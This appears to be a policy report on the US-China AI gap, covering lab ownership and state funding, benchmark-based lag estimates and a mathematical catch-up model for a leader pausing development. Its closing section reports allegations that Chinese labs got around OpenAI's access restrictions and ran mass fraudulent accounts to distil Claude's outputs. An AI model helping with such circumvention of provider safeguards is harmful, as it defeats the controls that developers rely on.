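# The US-China AI Gap: Private Industry, State Direction and What a Leader Gains from an Agreement

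## Who builds advanced AI in the United States and China

Laboratories in the United States and China build nearly all of the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. American companies make the strongest ones, and Chinese companies are some months behind. Most of China's leading laboratories are private companies, like their American counterparts, and the US government buys from its AI industry, protects it and restricts it. It is therefore only partly right to describe the contest as one between two economic systems, as commentators often do. The summary of Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?* (2026), a podcast discussion from a Washington research institute, says that private investment drives innovation in the United States and state policy planning drives it in China.

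This contrast leads to two opposite claims about speed. One is that private competition moves faster, because many firms stake their own money on different methods, investors abandon the weak ones early, and a company with a good model can raise billions without an official's approval. The other is that a state moves faster if it can concentrate money, electricity and engineers on one aim and spend years funding things that earn no profit, such as a domestic chip industry. *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, an analysis from CSIS, another Washington institute, contains evidence for both. American capital markets have given companies like OpenAI high valuations on limited revenue, which helps to pay for data centres, though investors can withdraw the money as easily as they put it in. Chinese industrial policy builds real productive capacity but holds down the market value of the firms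 that build it.

Before a government whose laboratories are ahead signs an agreement to slow or stop AI development, it has to judge how quickly its rival would narrow the gap if the rival cheated or if only one side held back. It also has to judge whether the rival government can make promises on behalf of the laboratories on its territory. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models such a pact mathematically and finds that a leader who holds back alone is left exposed, but that the two sides can both end up better off if they both hold back. In the model, how long the leader can safely pause depends on where the follower's progress comes from.

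### Basic terms

The frontier is the set of the most capable AI models at a given date, so a model can be at the frontier in spring and well behind it by autumn. Compute means the chips, data centres and power that a laboratory uses to train and run its models.

An open-weight model is one that anyone can download and run because its developer has published its weights, the numbers it learnt during training. Moonshot, a Beijing start-up, released the weights of its Kimi K3 model on 27 July 2026, and ChinaTechNews.com's *China’s Moonshot AI passes funding goal to hit $45.2 billion valuation* (2026) notes that developers could then alter the model and host it themselves. In the Brookings discussion, R. David Edelman, a former White House official, compares a closed model to a restaurant meal and an open one to the recipe. He adds that the recipe is often incomplete, since a company can publish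 the weights and keep the training data to itself.

In this report, diffusion means progress that a follower makes by using knowledge the leader produced. Policy writers also use the word for the spread of AI through an economy.

People who say that China is "six months behind" may mean any of three measures. Suppose the leader's best model scores 60 on a capability scale, the follower's best scores 50, and the leader first reached 50 six months ago. The capability gap is 10 points and the calendar lag is six months. Catch-up time is how long the follower would need to get from 50 to 60 if the leader stopped today. It depends on how fast the follower improves from now on, so it can't be determined from the other two measures.

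Gan shows that a follower's calendar lag can differ widely from the time it needs to catch up. In the model's main example, the follower has a calendar lag of six months but needs 12 months to catch a leader that has halted. About four fifths of the follower's initial progress comes from diffusion, and it has less to borrow as the gap narrows. If the same follower had the leader's compute and the same six-month lag, it would catch up in only 4.4 months. These figures come from an illustrative scenario and nobody has measured them for China, but they show why it matters whether a follower's progress is its own and who supplies its chips.

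### Who owns and funds the laboratories

"State-directed" can refer to who owns a laboratory, who funds it, who sets its goals or who limits what it may do. These are often different parties, even for a single laboratory.

Nearly every notable US model has come from a venture-backed company or a big technology firm (Gul, 2026, *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*). OpenAI and Anthropic were still privately held in October 2026, with private-market valuations of $953.8 billion and $1.32 trillion respectively (Asianet Newsable, *Watch Out OpenAI, Anthropic*). A non-profit foundation controls OpenAI, and Microsoft is a large shareholder. Amazon and Google own part of Anthropic. Google's parent company, Alphabet, is publicly traded, as is Meta. Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, is now part of his rocket company, SpaceX.

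China's two largest technology companies in AI are also private. Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, is listed in New York. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, belongs mostly to its founders, staff and international investors, though a state-backed investor took a 1 per cent stake and a board seat in one of its Chinese subsidiaries in 2021. Moonshot is the most conventional of the start-ups. Yang Zhilin, who had worked at Meta and Google, founded it in 2023, and its backers include Alibaba, Tencent and the venture arm of the food-delivery company Meituan. China Mobile, a state-owned telephone operator, joined its May 2026 funding round, according to iAfrica.com's *China's Moonshot AI Raises $2 Billion at $20 Billion Valuation*.

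DeepSeek, the Hangzhou laboratory whose cheap models startled Western investors in early 2025, began as a side project at High-Flyer, a hedge fund owned by DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng. High-Flyer funded the laboratory, which long refused outside capital. AsiaOne's *Chinese filing implies DeepSeek valuation of around $67b* attributes the change of mind in 2026 to the cost of computing capacity and staff benefits. Liang held nearly 90 per cent of DeepSeek before its first outside funding round that June, according to unnamed insiders cited in Mint's *DeepSeek becomes China’s most valuable AI startup after over $7.4 billion fundraise*. He put in about $3 billion himself, and most outside investors had to buy into a partnership that he manages.

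The Chinese state invested in that round through the National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund, a government guidance fund, which is a state-backed fund that buys stakes in companies in favoured industries. It had once planned to lead the round but eventually invested around $150 million, which buys roughly 0.3 per cent of the company at a valuation above $50 billion. The fund may have more influence than its small stake suggests. The Standard's *China's DeepSeek closes over US$7 billion funding with unusual deal structure* reports that it was the only outside investor that got voting rights and was exempt from a five-year ban on selling. That account originates with the news site The Information, and Reuters could not verify it.

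State investment grew in the next funding round. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026) found the state-controlled companies China Mobile and China Telecom, and a state-controlled entity under Citic Securities, listed in the company registry that November. They hold their shares through a vehicle that owns 17.3 per cent of DeepSeek. China Mobile supplied about 7.7 per cent of the vehicle's money, so its indirect stake should be near 1.3 per cent. Tencent and the battery maker CATL each put in more. Nothing in the registry suggests that any of the state investors could outvote DeepSeek's founder.

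Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, has closer ties to the state than the other start-ups. Researchers from Tsinghua University, a public university in Beijing, founded it in 2019. Its backers include Alibaba, Tencent and several local government funds, and NDTV Profit's *China’s OpenAI Rival Zhipu Debuts In HK After $558 Million IPO* credits their support with helping it win contracts from state-owned enterprises. Its shares have traded in Hong Kong since January 2026. A June filing, 智谱's *于2026年6月22日举行之年度股东会投票表决结果* (2026), shows that a vehicle of China's social security fund holds about 1.5 per cent, while Tang Jie, a Tsinghua professor and co-founder, holds about 6 per cent in his own name. The filing names only some shareholders, so the state's total share cannot be calculated from it. Z.ai's case suggests that a state can matter more to a company as a customer than as an owner.

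### State-run institutes

If the Chinese state built frontier AI directly, it would probably do so in its public research institutes. The two best known are the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which the science ministry and the city government helped set up in 2018, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. The Beijing academy started early on large models, and its Wu Dao 2.0 was among the biggest in the world in 2021. Tang Jie, who led that project, also co-founded Z.ai.

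Recent releases suggest that public institutes have a different role, adapting models that private companies have trained and given away. The science reporter 赵 (2026), in *六款大模型上线国家超算互联网AI社区*, describes six models that appeared within a month on the download platform of China's national supercomputing network. The Shanghai AI Laboratory built one of them, an agent model for scientific and engineering work called Atria Dawn Preview, on Z.ai's GLM-5.2. An institute in Shanghai started the project behind another, whose largest version is built on a DeepSeek model. A third, from a team with roots in the Chinese Academy of Sciences, uses Alibaba's Qwen for its language component.

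The Shanghai laboratory also released a science model, Intern-S2, which it claims matches closed systems such as Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on advanced mathematics. The comparison is the laboratory's own, and the Google model was already more than half a year old. On this evidence, neither institute has a model at the frontier, or even one level with the best from Chinese companies. Gul's long list of Chinese organisations with their own model families includes only companies.

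### Who sets the goals

China's central government has published goals for AI since at least July 2017, when the State Council, the country's cabinet, issued its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. The plan called for China to catch up with the world's advanced countries by 2020, achieve major breakthroughs by 2025 and become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The "AI+" initiative of 2025 shifted the emphasis to use, with targets for adopting AI in industry, research, consumer products and public services. A new five-year plan covers 2026 to 2030, and local governments are writing their own versions. Shanghai's version for emerging industries promises a linked system of chips, models and cloud services, along with public facilities for testing AI, according to a summary by the news site 界面新闻 (*上海：构建“芯—模—云”生态体系*, 2026).

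A laboratory can take money and encouragement from such plans and still have different goals. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at Brookings, calls the Chinese approach "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled" because officials want AI in factories, hospitals and government offices but are much less interested in artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do any mental task a person can. Yet The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time* reports that Liang told investors before the company's first outside funding round that he put basic research and AGI ahead of short-term profit. DeepSeek's work on chips does match the government's aims, since it has helped Huawei and other Chinese firms make their processors better at running large models. Chan's contrast may also be slightly too simple, because Shanghai's plan includes a research platform in which general AI would play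 the leading role.

American laboratories choose their own goals too, but the US government has helped shape the conditions they work in. Federal agencies paid for much of the university research from which modern AI grew. In 2025 the Defense Department signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, and the White House published an AI Action Plan with measures to speed up the construction of data centres. Since 2022 the government has also held back China, the main foreign competitor, with export controls that restrict sales of advanced chips and chip-making tools. It has also bought a stake in the chipmaker Intel. CSIS interprets that purchase as a sign that the US government likes to pick winning firms, whereas Chinese subsidies often go to whole sectors, whose companies then compete for the support.

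### Who sets the limits

Both governments have lately become most active in setting limits. In China, the Ministry of Commerce spent about a month in mid-2026 discussing with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai whether to restrict foreign access to the country's best models, according to Reuters sources cited in The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026). The talks covered models that the companies had not yet released, and the reports describe no final rule. The government had acted more firmly in April, when the state planning agency ordered Meta to unwind its $2 billion purchase of Manus, a start-up with Chinese founders. Broader rules on overseas deals followed in May.

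In June the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable and Mythos, then Anthropic's most advanced models. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it temporarily switched the models off for everyone. According to Mint's *Beijing meets Alibaba & ByteDance, mulls curbing overseas access*, the government later lifted the controls on Fable, but Mythos remained available only to selected American organisations. The government also asked OpenAI to begin with a limited preview of GPT-5.6 for chosen partners, according to The News International's *China may restrict access to its most advanced AI models*. Although Anthropic had no state owner and had chosen its own research goals, the government still decided who could use its product.

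Chan judges that US export controls have reduced the compute available to Chinese laboratories and slowed their progress in the near term. A Chinese company may trail its American rivals because of these controls, so its lag is poor evidence about the merits of Chinese planning.

### Two mixtures

The United States and China both mix private enterprise with state action. In both countries, companies own the leading laboratories and largely choose what to research. The Chinese state is more involved as a shareholder, customer and industrial planner, but both states intervene when they see a threat to national security. Companies also compete in both countries. Gul counts three American companies competing at the frontier and dozens of Chinese companies with competitive models, so someone who believes that rivalry between firms speeds up progress has a reason to expect fast progress from China.

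Regime type and state direction are separate variables. Regime type is how a country chooses and restrains its rulers, and state direction is how far the government sets the goals, funding or limits of a particular line of work. The United States was a democracy when its government ran the Apollo programme, and China was a one-party state when a hedge fund paid for DeepSeek. Regime type still matters, because a company in the United States can fight a government order in independent courts, while a company in China mostly cannot. But if Chinese laboratories turn out to be closing the gap, that alone will not show that authoritarian government or state planning is the cause.

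## How far behind Chinese models are, and whether the gap is closing

Most measurements from 2025 and 2026 put the best Chinese models four to eight months behind the best American ones. The measurements differ more on whether the gap is closing. Chinese laboratories gained ground between late April and mid-July 2026, but seem to have lost some of it by the end of November. Some sources give the gap as a few per cent, which sounds much smaller than half a year, but both figures can be true of the same pair of models.

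### Lags in months

The best Chinese model trailed the leading American one by an average of seven months between 2023 and December 2025, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI. The lag ranged from four months to 14, the time Chinese laboratories needed to pass OpenAI's GPT-4, which they did in May 2024. Epoch measures the lag with its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) into one scale, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. For each day, it counted how long ago the leading American model had been at the same level as the best Chinese model, treating scores within one point as equal.

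In May, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) published an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro that estimated a lag of about eight months. CAISI ran nine benchmarks in cyber security, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics, and combined the results using item response theory, a method from exam design. The method assumes that each model has a capability θ, each task has a difficulty δ, and the model's chance of solving the task is 1/(1 + e^−(θ−δ)). It then finds the values of θ and δ that best fit all the results together.

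CAISI reports capability on a scale where each additional 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds are about 13 times higher. On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 per cent of the time. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored about the same as GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025.

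The lag was shorter in the agency's next report. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), published in July, found the model about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which was six months older. On cyber tasks it matched Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) also found a shorter lag on cyber tasks, estimating that leading open-weight models, most of them Chinese, were four to seven months behind closed ones, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, reports that the recent open models behind this result were GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Jack Clark co-founded Anthropic, so he has a commercial interest in the comparison, but AISI did the analysis. AISI and its US counterpart, CAISI, then tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 together. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026)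 found the model significantly weaker on cyber tasks than the newest frontier models.

Autumn estimates of the gap range from four to nine months. In September, Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, put Chinese open-weight models four months behind, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind frontier US*. The 80,000 Hours podcast episode *China’s AI runs on American chips* gives six and a half months across dozens of tests. ChinaTalk's newsletter article *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* gave six to seven months in early December.

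The nine-month figure comes from Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, published on 27 November. The article forecasts that Chinese models could fall that far behind if American laboratories make distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one) harder. It gives no source for the forecast. The measured lag it cites, between Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5, is six to seven months.

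### How one dataset gives four months or eight

Alibaba released Qwen3-235B-Thinking on 25 July 2025. In scores published at the end of that year, Epoch AI gave it 145.3 points and gave the first version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, released on 25 March, 144.0. By this comparison, China was four months behind.

OpenAI had released a stronger model, o3, on 16 April, and it scored 146.8. In mid-December the best Chinese score in the table was 145.3, from Alibaba's newer Qwen3-Max, and this was practically the same as the best Chinese score in July. No Chinese model in the table had matched o3, so the lag behind it had reached eight months and was still growing.

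Both figures are correct. A follower's lag grows by a day each day until it releases a better model, and then drops suddenly. A measurement taken just before a strong Chinese release will therefore show a longer lag than one taken just after it.

The scores also change when Epoch AI recalculates the index with new test results. In the data it used in September 2026, o3 has 147.1 points and Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, from November 2025, has 146.1. The difference is just under one point, so by the one-point rule a Chinese laboratory had matched o3 in less than seven months. In the earlier edition the two models were 1.7 points apart. Revisions of this size are well within the margin of error, since the 90 per cent range for o3 alone is 145.3 to 148.5.

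The table below uses the September 2026 scores and a stricter rule, which requires a Chinese model to equal or beat the American score. The months are calculated from the release dates.

| American model | Released | Score | First Chinese model to reach it | Released | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 17 Dec 2024 | 142.7 | Qwen3-235B-Thinking (144.8) | 25 Jul 2025 | 7.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31 Mar 2025 | 144.6 | Qwen3-235B-Thinking (144.8) | 25 Jul 2025 | 3.8 |
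| o3 | 16 Apr 2025 | 147.1 | Kimi K2.5 (148.2) | 27 Jan 2026 | 9.4 |
| GPT-5 | 7 Aug 2025 | 150.0 | GLM-5.1 (150.9) | 7 Apr 2026 | 8.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 Nov 2025 | 153.1 | Qwen3.7-Max (153.6) | 19 May 2026 | 6.0 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 Dec 2025 | 155.1 | Kimi K3 (157.3) | 16 Jul 2026 | 7.2 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 5 Feb 2026 | 156.2 | Kimi K3 (157.3) | 16 Jul 2026 | 5.4 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 Mar 2026 | 158.6 | None by mid-August 2026 | – | over 5 |

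The seven completed lags average 6.7 months, close to the long-run average of seven, but they range from under four months to over nine. Releases are uneven, and a single strong model can end two lags at once, as Kimi K3 did, so one new model is weak evidence of a trend.

### Gaps in points and per cent

Stanford University's AI Index 2026 put the American lead at 2.7 per cent in March, based on ratings from Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. In October, Bloomberg Intelligence found a gap of about 3 per cent on LiveBench, a benchmark whose questions change regularly. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the state-run newspaper China Daily, called a gap of that size the lowest on record.

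A percentage lead in Arena ratings has no clear meaning because, as in chess, only the difference between two ratings matters. If the ratings are near 1,500, a lead of 2.7 per cent is about 40 points, and the chess formula predicts that voters will prefer the American answer about 56 times in 100. Adding 1,000 to every rating would leave that prediction unchanged but cut the lead to 1.6 per cent. A percentage is more meaningful on LiveBench, where scores are shares of correct answers, but it still doesn't show how long ago an American model first reached the Chinese model's score.

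A model that trails by 3 per cent in score can still be several months behind. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, its Epoch AI score was 5.2 points, or 3.2 per cent, below that of Claude Fable 5. But the most recent American record it beat, set by GPT-5.3 Codex, was more than five months old.

A gap in points can give a different impression from a lag in months. DeepSeek-V2 was about three points behind the best American model when it came out in May 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 was again about three points behind in January 2025. Over the same period, the lag fell by ten months. In May 2024 Chinese laboratories were only just reaching the level of GPT-4, which was 14 months old, but by January 2025 R1 had overtaken OpenAI's o1-mini, which was four months old.

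The lag in months shrank because the American frontier sped up. The best American score rose by less than three points between March 2023 and May 2024, so a three-point gap then equaled more than a year of progress. In September 2024, OpenAI released its first reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. The frontier has since risen by about 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without this ability. If the follower matches the leader's faster pace, the gap in points stays the same but takes fewer months to cover.

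The Intelligence Index from the testing company Artificial Analysis seems to show the gap narrowing and then widening sharply during 2026. In June, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 had 51 points and the American model Claude Opus 4.8 had 56, according to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. In August, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 each had 60 and Claude Opus 5 had 63 (*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, from the same publisher). By 27 November, the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 47 and Claude Fable 5.2 had 65.

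Much of this apparent fall comes from a change in the index. Moonshot is unlikely to have released a successor to Kimi K3 that was 13 points worse, and Tom's Hardware notes that Artificial Analysis had changed its method in the preceding weeks. Chinese models did worse on some of the tests Artificial Analysis added, such as one for how often a model makes things up. The 18-point gap is real on the new tests, but it can't be compared with August's three-point gap.

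### Why the tests disagree

Some benchmarks are now too easy to separate the best models. In CAISI's tests, DeepSeek V4 Pro solved 97 per cent of one set of high-school mathematics competition problems, and GPT-5.5 solved all of them. On PortBench, which tests how well a model can rewrite a program in another language, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 78. An average score will therefore show a much smaller gap if it gives more weight to mathematics than to software and cyber tasks.

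Whether developers have seen the test questions also matters. PortBench is a held-out test, meaning the agency has kept the tasks private so that developers can't train on them. DeepSeek's own report, based on benchmarks the company chose, suggests that V4 Pro was about as good as American models released two months earlier, whereas the agency estimated a lag of eight months. The agency had committed to its list of tests in advance, so it couldn't have picked the ones on which DeepSeek did badly.

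Kimi K3's results also depended on which tests were used. On the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published, it beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12, according to scaling01 in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*. It also did extremely well on an Arena ranking for designing attractive web pages. But it was clearly behind on the joint British and American tests, which measured skills such as writing software exploits.

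Developers everywhere have an incentive to do well on public tests. *GLM-5.3*, an article in the Interconnects newsletter, says companies commonly buy training data that targets the benchmarks on which they trail. This biases a comparison between countries only if one side does it more or gains more from it. However, the article also says GLM-5.3 is probably narrower than its American rivals, which would make public benchmarks overstate its overall ability somewhat.

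Results on PortBench, a private, held-out software test, are another reason to be careful about July's estimate that the overall lag had fallen from eight months to six. CAISI rated GLM-5.2 above DeepSeek V4 Pro overall, but on PortBench GLM-5.2 scored 42 per cent and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44 per cent, with margins of error of about five points, so the best Chinese score on the test had not improved.

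Many estimates also use open-weight models to represent China, which is usually reasonable because most leading Chinese laboratories publish their weights and the leading American ones don't. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed closed ones by an average of four months and eight points since January 2026. At the frontier's usual pace of 14 points a year, eight points would take about seven months, so the four-month figure probably depends heavily on how Epoch decides that two models are level.

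Open-weight models can't stand in for Chinese models as a whole when a Chinese company keeps its best model closed. Alibaba has sold access to Qwen3-Max and Qwen 4 without releasing their weights, so a study of open-weight models leaves them out and may make China look further behind than it is. Delayed releases have a similar effect. Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 because of the cyber security risk, so a study that dates models from when people can download them would date it too late.

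The gap is probably larger than it appears in public comparisons because of unreleased American models. Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which never had a general release, is missing from the September scores on the Epoch index. But CAISI tested it on a benchmark for building software exploits, where it scored 57 per cent, compared with 41 for GPT-5.5 and 21 for GLM-5.2. Chinese companies also have unreleased models, and outsiders can't tell how the two countries' best internal systems compare.

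### Who is moving faster

If Chinese models always match the American level of seven months earlier, the two sides are advancing at the same speed. With the frontier rising by 14 points a year, Chinese models would stay about eight points behind. To draw level in two years, they would have to gain about 18 points a year.

Epoch AI's September scores show that the gap between the best American and Chinese models widened and then narrowed. Between 25 July 2025 and 23 April 2026, the best American score rose by 14.2 points and the best Chinese score by 6.2, so the gap grew from 2.7 points to 10.7. Over the next 12 weeks, up to the release of Kimi K3, the Chinese score rose by 6.3 points and the American score by 0.8, which halved the gap to 5.2.

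Over the full year, the result depends on the starting date. From late July 2025 to mid-July 2026, the United States gained 15.0 points and China 12.6, so the gap widened. If the count starts two weeks later, just after OpenAI released GPT-5, the gap is 5.2 points at both the start and the end. Neither starting date supports the view that China was steadily catching up over that year.

News reports about the spring and summer of 2026 appear contradictory partly because they cover different points in this cycle. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* inferred a widening gap from the chart that accompanied the evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro. The evaluation's text gives only the eight-month lag and does not describe a trend. The Decoder suspected the American agency of a political agenda and pointed out that the Artificial Analysis index showed a fairly steady gap. Still, a widening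 gap matches the Epoch scores for that time, since the American lead had reached 10.7 points the day before DeepSeek released V4 Pro.

The measurements from the following months mostly show the follower moving faster. The American agency's estimate fell from eight months to six, the British institute found a shorter lag on cyber tasks, and the Artificial Analysis gap fell from five points to three between June and August. (That last comparison is rough, because the score for GLM-5.2 had itself moved from 51 to 53.)

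The American lead had probably widened again by the end of November. Estimates put it at six to seven months, whereas Kimi K3, which beat GPT-5.3 Codex's score in July, was released about five months after that model. Tom's Hardware attributes the change to tighter controls on chips and distillation. The evidence that the gap is widening is weaker than the evidence that it narrowed earlier, because it combines different methods and a revised index.

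Qian notes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that people kept describing China as catching up or even winning, even though evaluations over the past year consistently placed Chinese models behind American ones. She thinks many observers are still reacting to the shock of DeepSeek's success in early 2025.

President Trump has made the opposite claim, that the United States leads by a year or more. In the overall measurements, the only lag that long is the 14 months Chinese laboratories took to pass GPT-4, which they did in May 2024. The longest lag in the table above is 9.4 months, and most estimates from late 2026 are closer to six. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, put the lead at six to nine months in a remark quoted by 80,000 Hours, and his estimate fits the evidence much better. The United States may lead by a year in particular skills or in unreleased models, but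 a government that planned a pause around a year's lead would be relying on several months that the public measurements don't show.

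## How a follower catches up: own research and borrowed knowledge

Chinese laboratories match American models after about six or seven months, partly by working out the methods themselves and partly by learning from American papers, models and engineers. The balance between the two would become visible if American development stopped. The earlier figure, that a follower borrows about four fifths of its progress, rests on two judgments by a forecasting group.

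### The catch-up equation

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, splits the follower's speed into two parts:

speed = a + δG

Here a is the follower's own research, in capability points per month, and G is the capability gap. The follower closes a share δ of that gap each month through diffusion. (This δ is not the task difficulty in CAISI's testing formula.) It is a reasonable assumption of the model that a follower has more to borrow the further behind it is, and nothing to borrow once it has drawn level.

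When the leader halts, the gap shrinks at the speed a + δG. If the gap was G₀ at the halt, then after t months it is

G(t) = (G₀ + a/δ)e^(−δt) − a/δ

Setting this to zero gives the catch-up time, T*:

T* = ln(1 + u)/δ, where u = δG₀/a

The ratio u is the follower's borrowed progress divided by the progress from its own research at the moment of the halt. If u is 4, the follower borrows four points for every point it works out itself, so the borrowed share of its progress is u/(1 + u), or 80 per cent.

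A follower that was keeping pace before the halt was moving at a + δG₀, so its calendar lag was G₀/(a + δG₀) months. Dividing the catch-up time by this lag gives (1 + u)ln(1 + u)/u, which is 1 when the follower borrows nothing and rises as it borrows more. With borrowing, catch-up takes longer than the lag because the follower needed the wide gap to keep pace. Once the leader stops, the gap narrows, leaving the follower less to borrow and slowing its progress.

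In the earlier example, the leader is at 60 points and the follower is at 50, six months behind and gaining 1.67 points a month. If the follower would need 12 months to catch up once the leader halted, the ratio of catch-up time to lag is 2, so u must be about 3.9. Borrowing therefore supplies about 1.33 of the 1.67 points, or 80 per cent. The table shows what would happen after the halt.

| Months after the halt | Gap (points) | Borrowed (points a month) | Own research (points a month) |
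|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 1.33 | 0.34 |
| 3 | 5.9 | 0.78 | 0.34 |
| 6 | 3.1 | 0.41 | 0.34 |
| 9 | 1.2 | 0.17 | 0.34 |
| 12 | 0 | 0 | 0.34 |

The follower closes half the gap in less than four months and takes more than eight to close the other half. Over the whole year, its own research contributes about four of the ten points, so the 80 per cent applies only at the start.

Halving δ lengthens the catch-up time from 12 months to about 16. The effect is modest because a follower that borrows more slowly has more left to borrow later. With no diffusion, the follower would have to cover ten points at 0.34 points a month, which would take about 29 and a half months. These calculations assume the follower's own research stays constant. In Gan's full model, the follower's research capacity grows with its compute, and halving diffusion lengthens the catch-up time to 14.9 months.

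Borrowing can bring a follower close to the leader but not past it. If the leader in the example slowed to half its former speed, the gap would settle at about 3.7 points. The follower could overtake only if the leader advanced more slowly than the follower's own research would carry it, which here means at less than a fifth of the leader's former speed.

### Where the 80 per cent comes from

The six-month and 12-month figures both come from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. Its *How to pace the US frontier* puts the American lead at four to eight months and estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if the United States halted. The group's reasoning is that much of China's progress comes from distilling American models and using algorithms discovered in America. Gan's calculation therefore starts from a figure that already assumes a lot of borrowing,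 so it isn't independent evidence that the borrowing is large.

The result is also sensitive to the inputs. With the catch-up time fixed at 12 months, a four-month lag implies that the follower borrows 94 per cent of its progress, and an eight-month lag implies 58 per cent. Benchmarks give a rough value for the lag, but the catch-up time can't be checked in a similar way because no leader has ever halted. A catch-up time of nine months with a six-month lag would also imply a borrowed share of 58 per cent.

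Compute offers a partial check. Gan's full model assumes that a laboratory must quadruple its research compute to double its speed. The table applies this to a follower that stays six months behind. The compute figures in the two middle rows are calculated from that assumption.

| Borrowed share at the start | Own research, as a share of the leader's speed | Compute needed for it, as a share of the leader's | Catch-up time (months) |
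|---|---|---|---|
| 81% | 13% | 1.7% | 12.0 |
| 61% | 27% | 7% | 9.1 |
| 41% | 42% | 18% | 7.6 |
| 0% | 71% | 50% | 6.0 |

In the main scenario, the follower does only as much research of its own as the leader could do with 1.7 per cent of its compute. If Chinese laboratories had a tenth of the American total for research and used it equally well, their catch-up time would be between 7.6 and 9.1 months. A full-year estimate fits this model only if they have very little compute for original research or get much less out of it.

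### Papers, open models and people

Published research is probably the oldest channel and the hardest to measure, because nobody records what readers learn. In 2017, Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind almost all current language models. Every Chinese laboratory built on it, as did OpenAI and Anthropic.

A more recent case gives some idea of how much a follower can gain from one publication. In late 2024 Keller Jordan, an American researcher, published Muon, a new method for adjusting a model's weights during training. Within months Moonshot had adapted it to much larger models, and in 2025 the company trained Kimi K2 with a modified version. Moonshot's own experiments suggested that Muon needed only about half the compute of the standard method for the same result. Moonshot borrowed the idea, but making it work at that scale took original research, so it isn't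 obvious which part of Gan's equation the gain belongs to.

American laboratories now publish less about their best models. When OpenAI released its first reasoning models in September 2024, it gave few details of how it had trained them and hid most of their reasoning from users. Four months later, DeepSeek released R1 with a paper describing its method. Just knowing that reasoning models worked must have helped DeepSeek decide where to focus its effort, and a laboratory can't keep that knowledge secret once its product is on sale.

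Chinese companies used to benefit more from American open-weight models. In 2023, several of them built on the design of Meta's Llama models. By late 2026, the strongest open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, according to Tom's Hardware. A leading Chinese laboratory therefore has little to gain from American weights, and open-weight models now mainly spread knowledge among Chinese companies and from them to the rest of the world.

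People who change employers also bring knowledge with them, including unpublished knowledge about which experiments failed. Wu Yonghui left Google in early 2025 to lead AI research at ByteDance, and Yao Shunyu went from OpenAI to Tencent later that year. But DeepSeek's researchers mostly trained in China. Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of Stanford University's Hoover Institution traced the careers of about 200 researchers named on DeepSeek's papers in 2025. More than half had studied and worked only in China, and about a quarter had spent time at an American institution. These figures may understate how much knowledge moves this way, since a single senior engineer can bring the results of years of expensive trials.

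A follower could also catch up through theft. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing secrets about the company's AI chips and supercomputers while he worked with firms in China. The AI Futures Project warns that American companies are far from able to protect their models against a determined state. There is no public evidence that a Chinese laboratory has built a leading model from stolen weights.

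### What American companies and agencies allege

Most of the argument about borrowing concerns distillation. Companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. American laboratories object when a competitor distils their models without permission, usually through false accounts or resellers. Anthropic does not offer its Claude models commercially in China.

In February 2026, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and systematically collected its models' answers, according to Just Security, an American law and policy journal. The same month, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese start-ups, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of having more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic released a new model while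 it was watching MiniMax's campaign, and MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

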